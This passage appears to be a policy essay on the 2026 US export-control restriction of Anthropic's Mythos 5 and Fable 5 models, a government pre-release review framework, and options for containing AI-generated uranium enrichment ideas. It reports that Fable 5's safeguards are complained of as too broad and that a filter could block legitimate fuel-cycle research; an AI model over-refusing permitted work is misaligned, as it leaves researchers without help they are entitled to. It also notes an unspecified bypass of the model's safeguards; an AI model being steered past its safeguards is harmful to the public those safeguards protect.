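In June 2026 the US government quickly restricted a privately developed model. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations. It also released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

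Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that Anthropic could not easily tell which of its customers were foreign. It therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening.

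Lutnick gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way past the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

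The letter relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The other allows the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. This second power concerned use by foreign military intelligence, but the letter did not explain what such a use of these models might be, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The essay also suggested that Anthropic might have escaped the controls under an exception for software that is already widely available.

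Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June the Commerce Department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

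Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard for other developers to refuse.

### The review framework

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump had already told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack or defend computers. Under the order, the section on this framework cannot be read as authorising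 a compulsory licence. The order does not mention nuclear information.

Officials showed companies the finished framework on 4 August but had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare, a legal website. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employee access is limited, and a detailed log records who uses the model. Officials asked for models close to release rather than early versions.

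Since "national security risks" has no clear definition, reviewers could perhaps ask about nuclear subjects as well as hacking. They might then discover that a model was good at inventing enrichment methods, but they would not see the method it gave a customer three months later.

The framework also leaves out open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies these models might be added. Even then, a voluntary system would depend on developers wanting the US government's approval, which Chinese companies may not care about, according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). According to the framework, nothing in it restricts open models after their release. That assurance would not protect a developer whose model contained Restricted Data, because officials cannot waive an Act of Congress in an unpublished agreement.

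### How these measures compare with the SILEX decision

The government used a different kind of power each time:

| | SILEX, 2001 | Export controls, June 2026 | Review framework, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Export control law | Executive order |
| What it covers | Parts of one enrichment process | Foreigners' access to two entire models | Government access to closed models before release |
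| Consent | The companies cooperated | Anthropic obeyed under threat of penalties | Voluntary, though critics doubt it |
| Publicity | A short official notice | A private letter, which Anthropic disclosed | Unpublished |
| Duration | No end date, and 25 years so far | 18 days | Up to 30 days for each model |

DOE's own rule required it to publish a notice about SILEX, though the notice was vague, while the Commerce Department had no such duty for its Anthropic directive. The department often sends private letters of this kind about computer chips, but this order was new in the number of people it affected, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 18 June, House members from both parties wrote to ask for the reasons for the order (Duncan, 2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told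 a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, two governments spent months writing a joint guide to what was secret before DOE classified SILEX.

In both cases, though, the company did what the government wanted, and no judge decided whether the government could have forced it to. Anthropic had a stronger reason to fight because it was losing customers, while Silex was protecting one, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than 18 days.

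Export controls would be a poor way to contain an enrichment idea. The department can require a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, so it would have a more natural legal basis than it had for Mythos and Fable. The department might keep the engineer in Perth from using the model, but the graduate student in Texas, if she is American, could still receive the idea and show it to other Americans. Restricted Data rules would apply to her too, and would leave everyone free to use the model for other work if the developer could separate the idea from the rest.

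### DOE's own classified systems

DOE can avoid many of these difficulties by using AI inside systems that it has already approved for secrets. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud authorised for such data across the whole organisation, and it connects NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites. It will hold NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science, which includes SHINE's tool for recycling reactor fuel.

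An enrichment idea that appeared in this environment would cause little legal trouble. The people reading it would have clearances, and the computers would already protect it as Secret. The information would come from government work, so the Director of the Office of Classification could decide its classification without involving the Secretary or issuing a public notice.

Officials might also use the environment to test how many models produce the same idea, without leaving more copies of it on commercial servers. They could install open models themselves, but would need developers' help with closed ones.

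NNSA built the cloud for its own sites, however, and has not offered it to private inventors. GLE would need approval for any of its own systems that used AI with classified data, just as it needed approval to extend its classified network to a new headquarters. These arrangements would not have helped the Ohio equipment maker, which was looking for customers and did not know that it needed a classified computer.

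### Four policies

DOE and the companies behind SILEX chose negotiated classification. At its best, this approach gives the government binding control over the details while the inventor keeps the process and can sell it to approved partners. It also gives the inventor a reason to help officials identify what is secret, which officials may struggle to do alone. But negotiation is slow, and the government needs a counterpart who stands to gain from it. It could suit an equipment maker that wanted to turn its page 40 into a product, but not the student or the engineer in Perth.

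A duty to report would reach people unknown to officials. The 1972 notice applied only after a process had separated isotopes. That threshold spares officials from reading thousands of ideas that don't work, but it lets untested ideas circulate for years. If DOE removed it, the department would need many more staff, and users would have to be able to recognise an enrichment method. A better rule might keep the threshold for users but require developers to report any plausible method their staff came across, since developers are fewer and can hire specialists.

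No developer or agency seems to have proposed this publicly. OpenAI has called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release and for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Those rules would cover models, not what users invent with them. A reporting duty would also face the doubts that the House Committee on Government Operations raised in 1980 about compelling private citizens.

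Anthropic and NNSA support filtering, and Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A filter can stop an idea before the user reads it, every time the model produces it, which classification cannot do because it binds people one at a time. The main drawback is error, since a filter loose enough for engineers will miss some inventions and a strict one will obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic also concedes that no developer can yet make safeguards that are impossible to bypass. A filter on a company's servers also cannot screen the output of open-model copies running elsewhere.

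The remaining policy is to worry less about ideas and rely on controls over uranium and equipment. Anyone who obtains information about enrichment still needs uranium, suitable machines and skilled people, and governments can watch for all of these without reading anyone's conversations. Sceptics of nuclear filters lean towards this view. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, notes that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea developed nuclear weapons without a chatbot's help. Zhang and Henderson's doubt about restricting information that an ordinary model can reconstruct also lends some support to this view.

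North Korea is an awkward example for this policy, because controls on materials and equipment did not stop it either. Such controls work much better against private individuals than against governments, which may have their own uranium and industry. Governments would also struggle to control exports of lasers suitable for enrichment, a problem Snyder raised.

Controls on materials are probably already the main obstacle for the student in Texas and the engineer in Perth, since neither could get far without buying things that regulators watch. A hostile government is a more serious concern, but a paragraph describing an untested idea would save it little of the long engineering effort that SILEX has required. Details of a working process would save it much more. The case for classification therefore becomes stronger as an idea approaches a working machine, which is also when there is most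 likely to be a company to negotiate with. Before that point, filtering by AI developers seems a reasonable extra precaution if it does not block much ordinary research.

### Secrecy, scrutiny and fuel research

All the policies that restrict information disadvantage outsiders. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, criticises the American review of AI models for relying on a threshold that outsiders cannot see, so independent evaluators and allied governments cannot tell whether it is sensible, and companies cannot easily challenge a decision. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where officials can also demand access to models, but under a published law.

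American critics with different politics have made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the government was creating a licensing regime out of public view (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge so that the public could question it. The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models if the government had to disclose its use of that power and defend it in court.

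Governments have a better reason to keep enrichment details secret than a framework for reviewing software, because enrichment details could help someone make a weapon. But the SILEX case shows that secrecy about enrichment also has drawbacks for outside physicists and for GLE's neighbours in Kentucky.

AI developers could also hinder fuel research by filtering more than the law requires. A developer that wanted to avoid trouble might block even the fuel-cycle subjects that DOE presumes to be unclassified. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic says many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and other fields are too broad. DOE must weigh the public benefit of releasing information before it classifies anything, but a software company has no such duty, and a doctoral student whose questions about reprocessing go unanswered cannot appeal to an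 official.

Developers and DOE could reduce these problems without revealing what a filter detects. Anthropic and NNSA published error rates for their invented prompts while keeping the list of warning signs private. They could also publish how many real conversations the classifier flagged, how many of those proved harmless, and how many went to DOE. NNSA could let outside nuclear engineers with clearances try the filter on ordinary fuel-cycle questions and report how often it interfered with their work.
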